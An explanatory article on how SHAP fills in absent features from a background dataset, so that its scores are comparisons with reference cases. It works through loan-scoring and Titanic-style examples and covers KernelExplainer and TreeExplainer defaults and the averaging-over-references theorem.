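# How SHAP uses a background dataset to simulate absent features, and why its scores are comparisons

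## Shapley values and the problem of leaving a feature out

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input a score, which is positive if the input raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and it is now one of the most widely used of its kind. To measure what an input contributes, SHAP estimates what the model would have returned without it by replacing its value with values from a set of other cases, called the background dataset. The scores therefore explain how the prediction differs from the predictions for those cases, and choosing different cases can change the scores even if the model and the prediction stay the same.

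SHAP computes its scores using Shapley values, a rule from game theory. The rule requires the model's output with some features left out, but most models can't compute an output without a value for every feature. SHAP therefore fills in the missing values from other cases, which make up the background dataset.

### Dividing a result among players

A model, for present purposes, is a function f that takes a list of numbers and returns one number. The entries in the list are its features. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on three features: yearly income in thousands, existing debt in thousands, and years in the current job. Its model is

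score = 40 + 0.6 × income − 1.5 × debt + 2 × years.

An applicant, x, with an income of 60, a debt of 8 and four years in the job gets 72. This applicant is the explained input. Feature attribution divides the result among the three features to show the applicant or the bank how much each one mattered. Most models in use are far more complex than this one, and the effect of one feature often depends on the values of the others, which makes the division hard.

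Cooperative game theory deals with divisions of this sort. A cooperative game has a set of players and a value function v, which assigns a number to every subset of them. Each subset S is a coalition, and v(S) is what its members can earn together. The empty coalition normally earns nothing. Player i's marginal contribution to coalition S is the change in earnings when i joins, v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S).

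A member's marginal contribution depends on who is already in the group. Suppose Ana alone earns 10, Ben alone earns 20, and together they earn 50. Ana adds 10 alone but 30 if she joins Ben, and Ben adds 20 alone but 40 if he joins Ana. Paying each what they add by joining the other would take 70, but they earn only 50. *The Shapley Value*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives an extreme case in which only the full group earns anything, so each member adds the whole sum by joining the rest.

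Lloyd Shapley published a solution in 1953 in *A value for n-person games*. The players join one at a time in a random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player receives the average of what he or she adds on joining.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds |
|---|---|---|
| Ana, then Ben | 10 | 40 |
| Ben, then Ana | 30 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 | 30 |

The averages add up to 50 because the contributions in each order add up to 50. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, applied the same procedure to traders who each own one glove, where a matching pair is worth a dollar. One left-glove owner and one right-glove owner get 50 cents each. If a second right-glove owner joins, the left-glove owner's value rises to about 67 cents and the two others get about 17 cents each. The left-glove owner, whose glove is now scarce, adds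 a dollar unless he comes first, which happens in a third of the orders.

With more players it saves work to group the orders by who has joined before player i. For M players this gives the usual formula:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange them, (M − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange the players who come after, and M! orders in all. For the loan model, with features as players, the score for income is

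φ(income) = ⅓ [v(income) − v(∅)]
+ ⅙ [v(income, debt) − v(debt)]
+ ⅙ [v(income, years) − v(years)]
+ ⅓ [v(income, debt, years) − v(debt, years)].

Removing features one at a time can miss their contributions, as Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) show with a small example in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. A function returns 1 if at least one of two bits is 1, and both bits are 1. If either bit is hidden, the output is still certain to be 1, so this method gives each bit a contribution of zero, although together they determine the result. Shapley values use all the coalitions, including the one in which both bits are hidden. If each hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected output for that coalition is ¾, and learning either bit raises it to 1. Whichever bit is revealed first adds ¼ and the other adds nothing, so each bit gets ⅛ when averaged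 over the two orders, and together they account for the whole rise from ¾ to 1.

### The axioms and the additive form

People who use Shapley values usually justify the averaging by citing a theorem that the Shapley value is the only way of sharing that meets four conditions. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full group minus the worth of the empty coalition. Symmetry requires two players who add the same amount to every coalition to get the same share. The dummy condition gives nothing to a player who never adds anything. Additivity requires that if one game's values are the sums of the values in two other games with the same players, each player's share in that game is the sum of his or her shares in the other two.

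Some texts list three axioms instead of four. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* includes the dummy condition in its efficiency axiom, which requires that any set of players accounting for all the value receive all of it.

Additivity is the least obvious of the four as a principle of fairness, and the Shapley value can be proved unique without it. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*, proved that symmetry, efficiency and a strong form of monotonicity are enough. This monotonicity condition requires that a player's share not fall from one game to another if the player's marginal contribution to every coalition rises or stays the same. Lundberg and Lee apply the idea to models and call it consistency. If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, regardless of the other features, its score should not go down.

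For a single prediction, the features are the players and the full coalition is worth f(x). Efficiency then gives SHAP its additive form:

f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M

Here φ₀ is the base value, the worth of the empty coalition, which in SHAP is the model's average prediction over the background dataset. If the bank's base value is 59 and the applicant's prediction is 72, the three scores must add up to the difference, 13. They might be +15 for income, −6 for debt and +4 for years in the job. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. It lets readers treat the output as a running total. The "additive" in SHAP's name refers to this sum of scores, and the model itself need not be additive.

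### A model needs all its inputs

The formula for income uses eight values of v, one for each subset of the three features. The bank has only one of them, v(income, debt, years), which is the 72 that the model returned. The other seven require the model's output with at least one feature left out, and the model cannot produce a score without a figure for debt, for example. Entering zero does not help much, because zero is itself a value of the debt feature, and a favorable one. The result, 84, is the score of an applicant who owes nothing.

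Lundberg and Lee note that most models cannot handle arbitrary patterns of missing inputs. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) explain that the prediction fixes the worth of the full coalition, but whoever designs the method must still specify the worth of every smaller one. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) say that a satisfactory specification must agree with the model when every feature is present and must not depend on the values of the features it removes. Many rules meet both requirements. Their survey of 26 explanation methods found fourteen ways of removing features, including zeros, default values, blurring (for images) and several kinds of averaging. Two of the methods they describe, blurring and one version of the popular tool LIME, fail the second requirement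 because traces of the removed values still affect the result.

The most literal way to leave a feature out is to train a new model without it. To find what income adds to a coalition S, one trains a model on the features in S plus income and another on S alone, gives each model the applicant's values for its features, and subtracts the second prediction from the first. Repeating this for every S and averaging the differences with the formula's weights gives income's Shapley value. Štrumbelj and Kononenko used this procedure in 2009 to explain individual classifications, and Lundberg and Lee later described it for linear regression.

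Retraining fell out of use mostly because it takes so much computation. M features have 2^M subsets, so the full calculation requires training about that many models: 8 for the loan example, 1,024 for ten features and more than a billion for thirty. Using one existing model avoids the retraining, but Covert and colleagues note that an exact calculation must still go through all 2^M subsets unless it can rely on simplifying assumptions about the model or the data. For example, if the model is linear and the features are independent, the scores follow directly from the coefficients.

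The second drawback, which faster computing would not remove, is that the predictions for the smaller coalitions do not come from the original model, as Covert and colleagues observe. Suppose that people with high incomes also tend to have stayed longer in their jobs. A model trained without income may rely more on years in the job than the bank's model does. The resulting scores are a fair guide to how much the income column helps predict repayment, which is a different question from why this bank's model returned 72 for a particular applicant.

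TabPFN, a newer kind of model, makes the first drawback less severe. This neural network, pretrained on millions of synthetic tables, takes a set of training rows and a new case and returns a prediction in one pass, with no further training. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN*, Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) point out that "retraining" it without a feature only means deleting a column from the input table, so they could compute the retrained predictions exactly. The number of subsets still doubles with each added feature, and they sampled subsets rather than using them all. Their shortcut also applies only to TabPFN's own predictions.

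In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, Olsen and Christensen (2026) use the same network, TabPFN, to explain other models. TabPFN learns to predict the other model's output from the features in S alone. Its prediction estimates a conditional expectation, the average output given the values of the present features. They used only datasets with few enough features to evaluate every coalition. Their simulation had eight features, which gives 256 coalitions.

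By 2010, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had stopped retraining and instead averaged the existing model's output over possible values of the ignored features. SHAP's standard procedure uses the same kind of averaging, with values taken from the rows of the background dataset.

### Absent features and missing data

When SHAP treats a feature as absent, its value is still known, unlike a value missing from the data. The applicant's debt of 8 is on file, and the model used it to compute the score of 72. SHAP sets the debt aside for one step of the calculation and puts it back for the next. If the applicant had left the debt box on the form blank, nobody at the bank would know the debt, and someone would have to decide what to do before the model could return any score.

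Values that are actually missing from the data also affect SHAP scores, but in a different way. The usual remedy is imputation, which means filling each blank with an estimate. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares how different imputation methods change the SHAP values. *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features* (2026) covers data pooled from several sites, some of which lack whole groups of features. In that study, imputing those features before computing Shapley values biased the scores, with a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that did not impute. A bank with complete records would avoid this problem but would still have to find seven values of v.

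Some models accept blanks, so a blank can stand for an absent feature. Whether this works depends on why entries were blank in the training data. If the applicants who skipped the debt question mostly had large debts, the model will have learned to give lower scores when the answer is blank, so the supposedly absent feature will still lower the score. The approach is safer when the developers blanked out entries at random during training, so that a blank gives no information about the applicant.

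The 2017 paper adds to the confusion by calling one of its properties missingness. Lundberg and Lee represent the input being explained as a string of ones and zeros, with a zero for each feature the input lacks, and missingness requires those features to get a score of zero. A complete loan application has only ones, so the property does not affect its scores. Missingness also does not apply to the coalitions inside the formula, where every feature is absent from some coalitions and can still get a large score.

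### The value function as a separate choice

In the two-bit example, the scores depend heavily on the rule for absent features. When hidden bits were equally likely to be 0 or 1, each bit received ⅛. Some of the methods in Covert and colleagues' survey replace absent features with 0 instead. Under that rule, the output is 0 when both bits are hidden and 1 when either is revealed, so each bit receives ½. The scores are four times as large, although the function and the input are the same. Both sets of scores are Shapley values and satisfy all four axioms.

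The axioms determine how to share the credit once someone has specified v(S) for every coalition, but they leave open what v(S) should be. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) raise this point in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* against the way researchers had used the axioms to justify SHAP. They conclude that the variety of possible value functions makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless for explaining models. That goes a little too far, since the theorem still rules out every other way of sharing the credit for a given v. But it does not determine which v a bank should use, and researchers have not agreed on one. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2025) argues that several of the proposed alternatives, including Sundararajan and Najmi's, have critical limitations too.

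## How SHAP fills in absent features from background rows

The bank can find its seven missing values of v without training another model. SHAP builds artificial applicants by combining some of the real applicant's feature values with some from a row of the background dataset, which describes another person. It then runs the existing model on these artificial applicants and averages the predictions.

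### One coalition at a time

For a coalition S, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Take one row r from the background dataset. This row is the reference.
2. Build a composite input, which keeps the explained input's values for the features in S and takes all its other values from r.
3. Run the model on the composite input and record the prediction.
4. Do the same with every other background row and average the predictions. The average is v(S).

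Repeating this for every coalition supplies all the numbers that the Shapley formula needs. For a background dataset of N rows, r⁽¹⁾ to r⁽ᴺ⁾, the rule is

v(S) = (1/N) Σⱼ f(x_S, r⁽ʲ⁾_S̄)

where x_S stands for the explained input's values on the features in S, and r⁽ʲ⁾_S̄ for row j's values on all the others.

Suppose the bank's background dataset holds two past applicants. One had an income of 50, a debt of 6 and three years in the job, and the other had an income of 20, a debt of 2 and one year in the job. The applicant being explained has an income of 60, a debt of 8 and four years in the job. The table gives every composite input as (income, debt, years), with the applicant's own values in bold.

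| Present features | Composite with row 1 | Prediction | Composite with row 2 | Prediction | v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (50, 6, 3) | 67 | (20, 2, 1) | 51 | 59 |
| income | (**60**, 6, 3) | 73 | (**60**, 2, 1) | 75 | 74 |
| debt | (50, **8**, 3) | 64 | (20, **8**, 1) | 42 | 53 |
| years | (50, 6, **4**) | 69 | (20, 2, **4**) | 57 | 63 |
| income, debt | (**60**, **8**, 3) | 70 | (**60**, **8**, 1) | 66 | 68 |
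| income, years | (**60**, 6, **4**) | 75 | (**60**, 2, **4**) | 81 | 78 |
| debt, years | (50, **8**, **4**) | 66 | (20, **8**, **4**) | 48 | 57 |
| all three | (**60**, **8**, **4**) | 72 | (**60**, **8**, **4**) | 72 | 72 |

With no features present, the composites are simply the two background applicants, and their average prediction, 59, is the base value. Income's score is then

⅓ (74 − 59) + ⅙ (68 − 53) + ⅙ (78 − 63) + ⅓ (72 − 57) = 15.

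The same calculation gives −6 for debt and +4 for years in the job. Added to 59, the three scores give 72. All four differences for income are 15 because the bank's model adds a separate term for each feature. If income counted for more among people with large debts, the differences would vary and income's score would depend on the weights.

All the absent values in a composite come from the same row. When only income is present, a debt of 6 always comes with three years in the job and a debt of 2 with one year. The composites therefore keep any relationship between debt and years in the job from the background dataset, but not the link between those two features and income, so some may describe people who are unlikely to exist. shapiq, another Python package for Shapley-based explanations, offers drawing whole rows in this way as an explicit setting.

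### How the 2017 paper reached this rule

Lundberg and Lee started from a different definition of v(S), a conditional expectation, and reached the averaging rule by simplifying it. With z standing for a case drawn at random from the population, their steps are:

v(S) = E[ f(z) | z_S = x_S ]

= E[ f(x_S, z_S̄) | z_S = x_S ]

≈ E[ f(x_S, z_S̄) ], assuming that the features are independent

≈ f(x_S, E[z_S̄]), assuming also that the model is linear

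For the coalition in which only income is present, the original definition of v(S) is the average score of all applicants who earn exactly 60. The second line is the same average, written to show that only debt and years still vary. This average is hard to compute because the bank may have few applicants with that income, and once two or three features are present, it may have none who match on all of them.

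The independence assumption removes this difficulty. If debt and years in the job are unrelated to income, their values have the same distribution among people who earn 60 as among everyone else, so any applicant can supply them. The four-step procedure computes this third line, with the background rows representing the population. People call this version marginal or interventional SHAP, and the version that keeps the original condition is conditional SHAP. Lundberg and Lee presented the marginal version as an approximation to the conditional one, though later authors dispute whether the conditional one is the right target. The independence assumption was already in use by 2017, in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling method, LIME, and DeepLIFT, a method for explaining neural networks.

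Assuming linearity saves more work, because one composite input then replaces the whole background. In the example, the average background applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 4 and two years in the job. With income present, the composite (60, 4, 2) gets a score of 74, the same as the average of the 73 and 75 in the table. The two calculations always give the same result for a linear model.

For other models, averaging the outputs over the background rows can give very different scores from using a single average row. Suppose the bank starts deducting 10 points from anyone with a debt above 5, which lowers the applicant's score to 62. One of the two background rows has a debt above 5, so averaging over the rows includes the deduction half the time when debt is absent. The base value is then 54 and debt's score is −11. The average row has a debt of 4, which doesn't trigger the deduction,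 so using that row gives a base value of 59 and a debt score of −16.

For a linear model with independent features, Lundberg and Lee give the score as φᵢ = wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where wᵢ is the feature's coefficient. For income this is 0.6 × (60 − 35) = 15, as before. But they mistakenly set the starting point, φ₀, to the model's constant term. For the bank that term is 40, and adding the three scores gives 53 instead of 72. The starting point should be the prediction for the average row, which is 59. The two values are equal only in special cases, such as when every feature has an average of zero.

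None of these steps reduces the number of coalitions. For that, Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which finds the scores by linear regression. Each coalition becomes one observation, with a 1 for every present feature, a 0 for every absent one and v(S) as the outcome. The fitted coefficients are exactly the Shapley values if each coalition has the weight

(M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

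where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. The weight is infinite for the empty and full coalitions, which forces the scores to start at the base value and end at f(x). With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five.

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate, Kernel SHAP fits the regression to a sample of them. In Lundberg and Lee's tests on decision trees, it needed fewer model runs than earlier sampling methods for similar accuracy. Sampling makes the scores noisier, but sampling more coalitions reduces the noise, and the scores converge to values that depend on which background rows are used.

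### What the software does by default

Most people use this procedure through the Python package SHAP, whose current release, 0.54.1, dates from 16 October 2026. The defaults described here come from documentation written around version 0.52, released in May. For the 0.53 release candidate, SHAP's developers list faster code for masking tables but no new background defaults.

KernelExplainer, the package's version of Kernel SHAP, works with any model because it needs only predictions. In its documentation, SHAP's developers say that it imitates a missing feature by substituting values from the background rows. If the background is a single row of zeros, for example, it sets a missing feature to zero. The developers suggest using the whole training set as the background for small problems, and a single reference or a k-means summary for larger ones.

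KernelExplainer also limits the number of coalitions it evaluates. The default is 2,048 plus two for each feature, which is enough to cover every coalition for up to eleven features. Since version 0.47, it has also selected ten features by default before fitting the regression, and any others get a score of zero. A feature may therefore score zero because of this setting, even if the model uses it.

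The k-means summary divides the rows into k groups and keeps one average row for each, weighted by the number of rows it represents. According to the documentation of Interpret-Community's *interpret_community.common.gpu_kmeans module*, a faster function based on SHAP's own, the function also rounds each value to the nearest one in the data. This keeps a feature such as the number of dependents from taking the value 1.7. But the rounding treats each feature separately, so a summary row can still be a combination of values that no applicant had. With k = 1, the summary is close to the average row from the last of the 2017 simplifications, and the problem with the debt deduction returns, though a larger k usually reduces it.

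Newer parts of the package use a masker, a component that hides features and supplies their replacements. The standard masker for tables, Independent, uses at most 100 rows of the background dataset by default. If a user supplies 50,000 rows, SHAP computes the scores from a subsample of 100. The user can raise the limit with max_samples, and the developers describe 1, 10, 100 or 1,000 rows as reasonable choices. The Partition masker, which groups correlated features, has the same default limit.

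A bank that supplies its full training set may believe it is comparing the applicant with everyone in the set, when SHAP is using only 100 of them. According to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026), version 0.52 logs a message whenever the package subsamples the background. But this is an "info" message, which Python hides unless the user turns on messages of that level.

The R package *kernelshap*, a separate implementation of the same method, has a different default. If the user supplies no background, it draws 200 rows from the data to be explained. If there are between 50 and 200 rows to explain, it uses all of them, and if there are fewer than 50, the user must supply a background. ModelOriented, the group that publishes the package, introduced this option in version 0.7.0 in August 2024. The package was at version 0.9.1 in June 2026 (ModelOriented, *kernelshap 0.9.1*).

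Where the rows come from matters more here than whether there are 100 or 200. If the bank uses *kernelshap* to explain this month's 400 rejected applications and supplies no background data, the background will consist of 200 of those rejected applicants. The base value will be their average score, and the SHAP scores will show how each rejected applicant differs from other rejected applicants. The package's documentation describes the background as often being a subset of the training data, typically 50 to 500 rows, but the user has to supply that subset.

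The R package copies the whole background dataset and overwrites each present feature's column with the applicant's value. For the coalition with only income present, it would set both incomes in the two-row table to 60 and leave the debts and years unchanged. This produces the same composite inputs as before.

Images and text rarely have a table of background rows. SHAP's Image masker fills a hidden part of an image by blurring, by inpainting (which fills the gap from the surrounding picture) or with an array of values that the user supplies. Its Text masker replaces a hidden word or part of a word with the language model's mask symbol, or with "…" if the model has none. The Text masker produces one altered text for each coalition, without averaging, so the reference for a film review is in effect a review made of blanks.

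### Trees that carry their own background

Decision trees make SHAP scores much faster to calculate, and the user doesn't have to supply a background. A decision tree sends a case through yes-or-no splits until it reaches a leaf, which holds the prediction. Many widely used models for tabular data, such as XGBoost and random forests, combine large numbers of trees. The package's tool for these models, TreeExplainer, has two modes.

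The interventional mode computes marginal SHAP as described above, using a background dataset. SHAP's developers recommend 100 to 1,000 random rows. The path-dependent mode instead uses counts that the tree model stored during training. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the number of training cases that went that way.

A small tree shows how the modes differ. A lender trains it on 1,000 past applicants, and the first split is on debt. The 600 applicants with debts below 5 get a score of 70. The tree then splits the other 400 by income. The 300 who earn at least 50 get a score of 60, and the 100 who earn less get 30. The new applicant has a debt of 8 and an income of 60, so their score is 60.

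Suppose debt is present and income is absent. The debt of 8 leads to the second split. The path-dependent mode uses the 300 and 100 cases recorded there, so v(debt) = ¾ × 60 + ¼ × 30 = 52.5. The interventional mode, with all 1,000 training applicants as its background, also uses the incomes of the 600 people with small debts. If only 150 of those 600 earn at least 50, then 450 of all 1,000 applicants do, and v(debt) = 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 30 = 43.5.

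| | Base value | Debt | Income | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 63 | −8.25 | +5.25 | 60 |
| Interventional, all training rows | 63 | −12.75 | +9.75 | 60 |

Both rows use the same tree, applicant, 1,000 reference cases and base value, and differ only in the rule for filling in the absent feature.

In this example, the path-dependent mode reflected the link between income and debt because it counted incomes only among people with larger debts. It doesn't reflect that link when income is present and debt is absent. The split on debt comes first, so the mode weights the two branches by the 600 and 400 cases recorded there and gets 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 60 = 66. But two-thirds of applicants who earn at least 50 have larger debts, so the true average for applicants with those incomes is about 63. The mode is therefore a mixture of marginal and conditional SHAP, because whether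 it reflects a correlation depends on the order of the splits.

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) calls the version with a background dataset the most accurate. That description is right for a user who wants marginal SHAP for a chosen set of cases. But the versions with and without a background dataset generally measure different quantities, and neither is simply a less accurate form of the other.

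Path-dependent scores are also comparisons, although the user doesn't choose the comparison cases. The stored counts describe the training data, so if the lender added extra defaulters to that data, they affect the base value and every score. To compare the applicant with a different group, the lender has to supply a background dataset and use the interventional mode.

Since version 0.47, released in March 2025, TreeExplainer has automatically used the interventional mode if the user supplies a background and the path-dependent mode otherwise (the "auto" setting). Adding or removing the background argument therefore changes both the comparison cases and the rule for filling in absent features. The first example on the SHAP package's page trains an XGBoost model on house prices and creates the explainer from the model alone, so anyone who copies it gets the path-dependent mode.

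The mode also limits which model outputs a user can explain. By default, TreeExplainer's scores for a two-class XGBoost classifier add up to the log odds, a transformed version of the probability. Only the interventional mode, which requires a background dataset, can produce scores that add up to the probability itself.

### What each extra row costs

SHAP builds a separate composite input for each background row in each coalition, so an exact calculation with M features and N rows takes about N × 2^M predictions for each case explained. The loan example took 16 predictions. Ten features and 100 rows take 102,400, and ten features and 1,000 rows take 1,024,000. Explaining 1,000 applicants multiplies either figure by nearly 1,000, because SHAP can reuse only the predictions for the background rows themselves.

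Sampling reduces the number of coalitions from 2^M, but each one still needs a prediction for each of the N background rows. With 30 features, KernelExplainer samples 2,108 coalitions by default, which requires 210,800 predictions per applicant with 100 background rows, or 2,108 with a single reference row. *kernelshap* calculates exact values by default for up to eight features. With eight features, this takes 254 coalitions besides the empty and full ones, or 50,800 predictions with 200 background rows. Its documentation advises against exact calculations for more than ten features.

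If an applicant and a background row have the same value for a feature, replacing it changes nothing, so SHAP's maskers let the software skip model runs when none of the hidden values would change. SHAP's SamplingExplainer can take a very large background dataset because it draws samples from it instead of running through every row.

The largest reductions in computing time are for tree models. In the interventional mode, explaining n cases against m background rows has traditionally taken time proportional to m × n. Nadel and Wettenstein credit an earlier algorithm, PLTreeShap, with reducing this to m + n by processing the background once in advance. Their own algorithm, WOODELF, also scales with m + n but runs faster. In one test they explained 3 million cases against 5 million background rows with 127 features, 15 trillion pairs in all. WOODELF took 162 seconds on an ordinary processor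 and 16 seconds on a graphics processor, compared with 44 minutes for the best previous method on any hardware.

With such algorithms, a lender that uses tree models has little reason to limit its background to 100 rows for speed. But they rely on the structure of the trees, so they don't work for other kinds of models. Kernel SHAP uses only a model's predictions, and it has to run the model on every composite input. Users of other models can therefore still save a good deal of time by choosing a small background, though their scores then depend more on which rows it contains.

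## A SHAP value as an average of one-to-one comparisons

If the background dataset has a single row, SHAP compares the explained input with that row, the reference, and divides the difference between their predictions among the features. With a larger background, each feature's SHAP score is the average of its scores from these comparisons, one for every row.

The bank's background dataset has two applicants. The one in row 1 scores 67, which is 5 points below the explained applicant's 72. Compared with that applicant, the explained applicant earns 10 more, which adds 6 points; owes 2 more, which subtracts 3; and has spent one more year in the job, which adds 2. The applicant in row 2 scores 51, and the same calculation divides the 21-point difference among the three features.

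| Reference | Its prediction | Income | Debt | Years | Difference from 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 67 | +6 | −3 | +2 | 5 |
| Row 2 | 51 | +24 | −9 | +6 | 21 |
| Average | 59 | +15 | −6 | +4 | 13 |

The bottom row contains the same base value and scores that SHAP's procedure gave when it averaged the predictions first.

### The result and its proof

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, proved that the two calculations agree for every model. For an explained input x and a reference r, they define a game in which a coalition S is worth

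v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_S̄) − f(r)

This is the change in the prediction when the features in S switch from the reference's values to those of x. The empty coalition has value zero and the full one has value f(x) − f(r), so the scores add up to that difference by the efficiency property. Subtracting f(r) doesn't affect the scores, because it cancels out of every marginal contribution.

Their Proposition 1 states that the marginal SHAP value for a reference distribution D is the expected Shapley value against a single reference R drawn from D:

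φᵢ(D) = E[ φᵢ(R) ]

For a background of N rows, the proof takes a few lines. Let w(S) be the weight that the Shapley formula gives to coalition S, and let vⱼ be the single-reference game for row j. SHAP's v(S) is the average of the vⱼ(S) plus the base value, which cancels out of the differences. Therefore

φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

= Σ_S w(S) × (1/N) Σⱼ [ vⱼ(S ∪ {i}) − vⱼ(S) ]

= (1/N) Σⱼ Σ_S w(S) [ vⱼ(S ∪ {i}) − vⱼ(S) ]

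= (1/N) Σⱼ φᵢ(vⱼ)

The third line swaps the order of the two sums. The expression inside the sum over rows is then the Shapley formula for row j alone.

Changing the order works because the Shapley formula is linear in v. It multiplies each coalition's worth by a fixed number and adds the results. If one game is a weighted sum of others, its Shapley values are therefore the same weighted sum of theirs, even if the model isn't linear. Merrick and Taly use this property as an axiom, Linearity, which extends the additivity axiom to weighted sums of games.

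The proof requires every coalition to use the same references with the same weights, as marginal SHAP does. Proposition 1 doesn't apply to conditional SHAP or TreeExplainer's path-dependent mode, because the cases they average over depend on which features are present.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) proved a similar theorem in the same year, in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They write the Shapley value as an average over the orders in which features can join, then swap the order of that average and the one over background rows. For any fixed background, the average of the single-reference scores equals the true SHAP values. They write that it "approaches" them, but it is an approximation only when the rows are a sample from a larger population. They start the proof from the conditional expectation and replace it with the interventional one in the next line. This changes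 the quantity unless the features are independent, so their theorem, too, is about marginal SHAP.

### Averaging scores instead of rows

Chen and colleagues needed the theorem for DeepSHAP, a method that explains a neural network by passing scores backward through its layers. DeepSHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which compares the input with one reference at a time. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee used the average input as that reference. The theorem instead supports running the method separately for each background row and averaging the scores. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) restates the result, with linear models as the only exception.

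The bank's 10-point deduction for debts above 5 shows why averaging the background rows can change the scores for other models. Debt scored −11 with the two background rows, which is the average of −3 against the applicant in row 1, who also gets the deduction, and −19 against the applicant in row 2, who avoids it. Averaging the rows replaces these two applicants with one who avoids the deduction, and debt scored −16 against that applicant.

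Using one reference can also make a method miss parts of the input, because a feature scores zero whenever x and r have the same value for it. Chen and colleagues trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and explained its predictions with an all-zero reference. Darker regions of the photographs got low scores, but with 1,000 random references instead, they could get substantial scores too. Chen and colleagues support this only with example images, but it would be expected if dark pixels have values close to the reference's.

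### A young boy's predicted survival

The bank's model adds a separate term for each feature, so every comparison is easy to divide among the features. The composite inputs matter more when features interact. SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* gives an example small enough to work out by hand, with 40,000 simulated passengers loosely based on the Titanic. It has two yes-or-no features: whether the passenger is young and whether the passenger is female. All the women and children survive and all the adult men die. An XGBoost model trained on these passengers predicts almost exactly 1 for anyone who is young or female and almost exactly 0 for everyone else.

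The input being explained is a young boy, for whom the model predicts 1. We can compare him with only four kinds of passenger. The table shows the composite passenger for each coalition and the prediction for that passenger.

| The boy's features that are present | Against an adult man | Against an adult woman | Against a boy | Against a girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | adult man, 0 | adult woman, 1 | boy, 1 | girl, 1 |
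| age | boy, 1 | girl, 1 | boy, 1 | girl, 1 |
| sex | adult man, 0 | adult man, 0 | boy, 1 | boy, 1 |
| both | boy, 1 | boy, 1 | boy, 1 | boy, 1 |

With two features, each feature's score is the average of what it contributes when added first and when added second. Compared with an adult man, the boy's age contributes 1 in both orders and his sex contributes nothing, so age scores 1 and sex scores 0.

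The model predicts that an adult woman survives too, but comparing the boy with her still gives nonzero scores. If we replace her age with the boy's first, she becomes a girl and then a boy, and the prediction stays at 1 throughout. If we replace her sex first, she becomes an adult man, and the prediction falls to 0 before the boy's age raises it back to 1. Age therefore adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, while sex adds 0 and −1. Averaging over the two orders gives a score of 0.5 for age and −0.5 for sex. These sum to zero because the predictions for the boy and the woman are equal. When the comparison is with another boy or a girl, the prediction never changes, so both scores are 0.

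The scores for any background are now a weighted average of these four pairs. The simulated passengers fall into the four groups in nearly equal numbers, which gives:

| Background | Who is in it | Base value | Age | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | a quarter from each group | 0.75 | 0.375 | −0.125 |
| Those who died | adult men | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Survivors | a third each of women, boys and girls | 1 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
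| Girls only | girls | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For everyone, the age score is (1 + 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4 and the sex score is (0 − 0.5 + 0 + 0) / 4.

The boy's sex scores −0.125 even though a young passenger survives whether male or female. SHAP's developers explain that the scores also account for a feature's effect when the other features are unknown. The separate comparisons show more exactly that the whole negative score comes from adult women. In those comparisons, one composite passenger has the boy's sex and the woman's age, and the model predicts that this passenger will die. If the background contains no adult women, the boy's sex scores zero.

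### The figures in SHAP's documentation

The current version of SHAP's page gives slightly different scores. The code passes all 40,000 passengers to TreeExplainer as the background, and gets a base value of 0.76, an age score of 0.385 and a sex score of −0.145. The comparisons are simple enough that we can work backward from these numbers to the makeup of the background. The base value is the share of passengers who survive, so 24% must be adult men. The sex score is minus half the share of adult women, so adult women must make up 29%. The age score should then be 0.24 + 0.29/2 = 0.385, which matches the output.

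A sample of 100 passengers with 24 adult men and 29 adult women would give exactly these figures. The full dataset almost certainly would not, because with 40,000 passengers, each group's share should typically be within a few tenths of a percentage point of 25%. The survivors' scores of 0.14 and −0.14 also suggest a sample, because they would require 28 adult women among 100 survivors, while about a third of all the survivors are adult women.

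An older version of SHAP's *Explaining a simple OR function* has a base value of 0.7507 and scores of 0.3761 and −0.1268. By the same arithmetic, its background dataset had 24.9% adult men and 25.4% adult women, about what we would expect from all 40,000 passengers.

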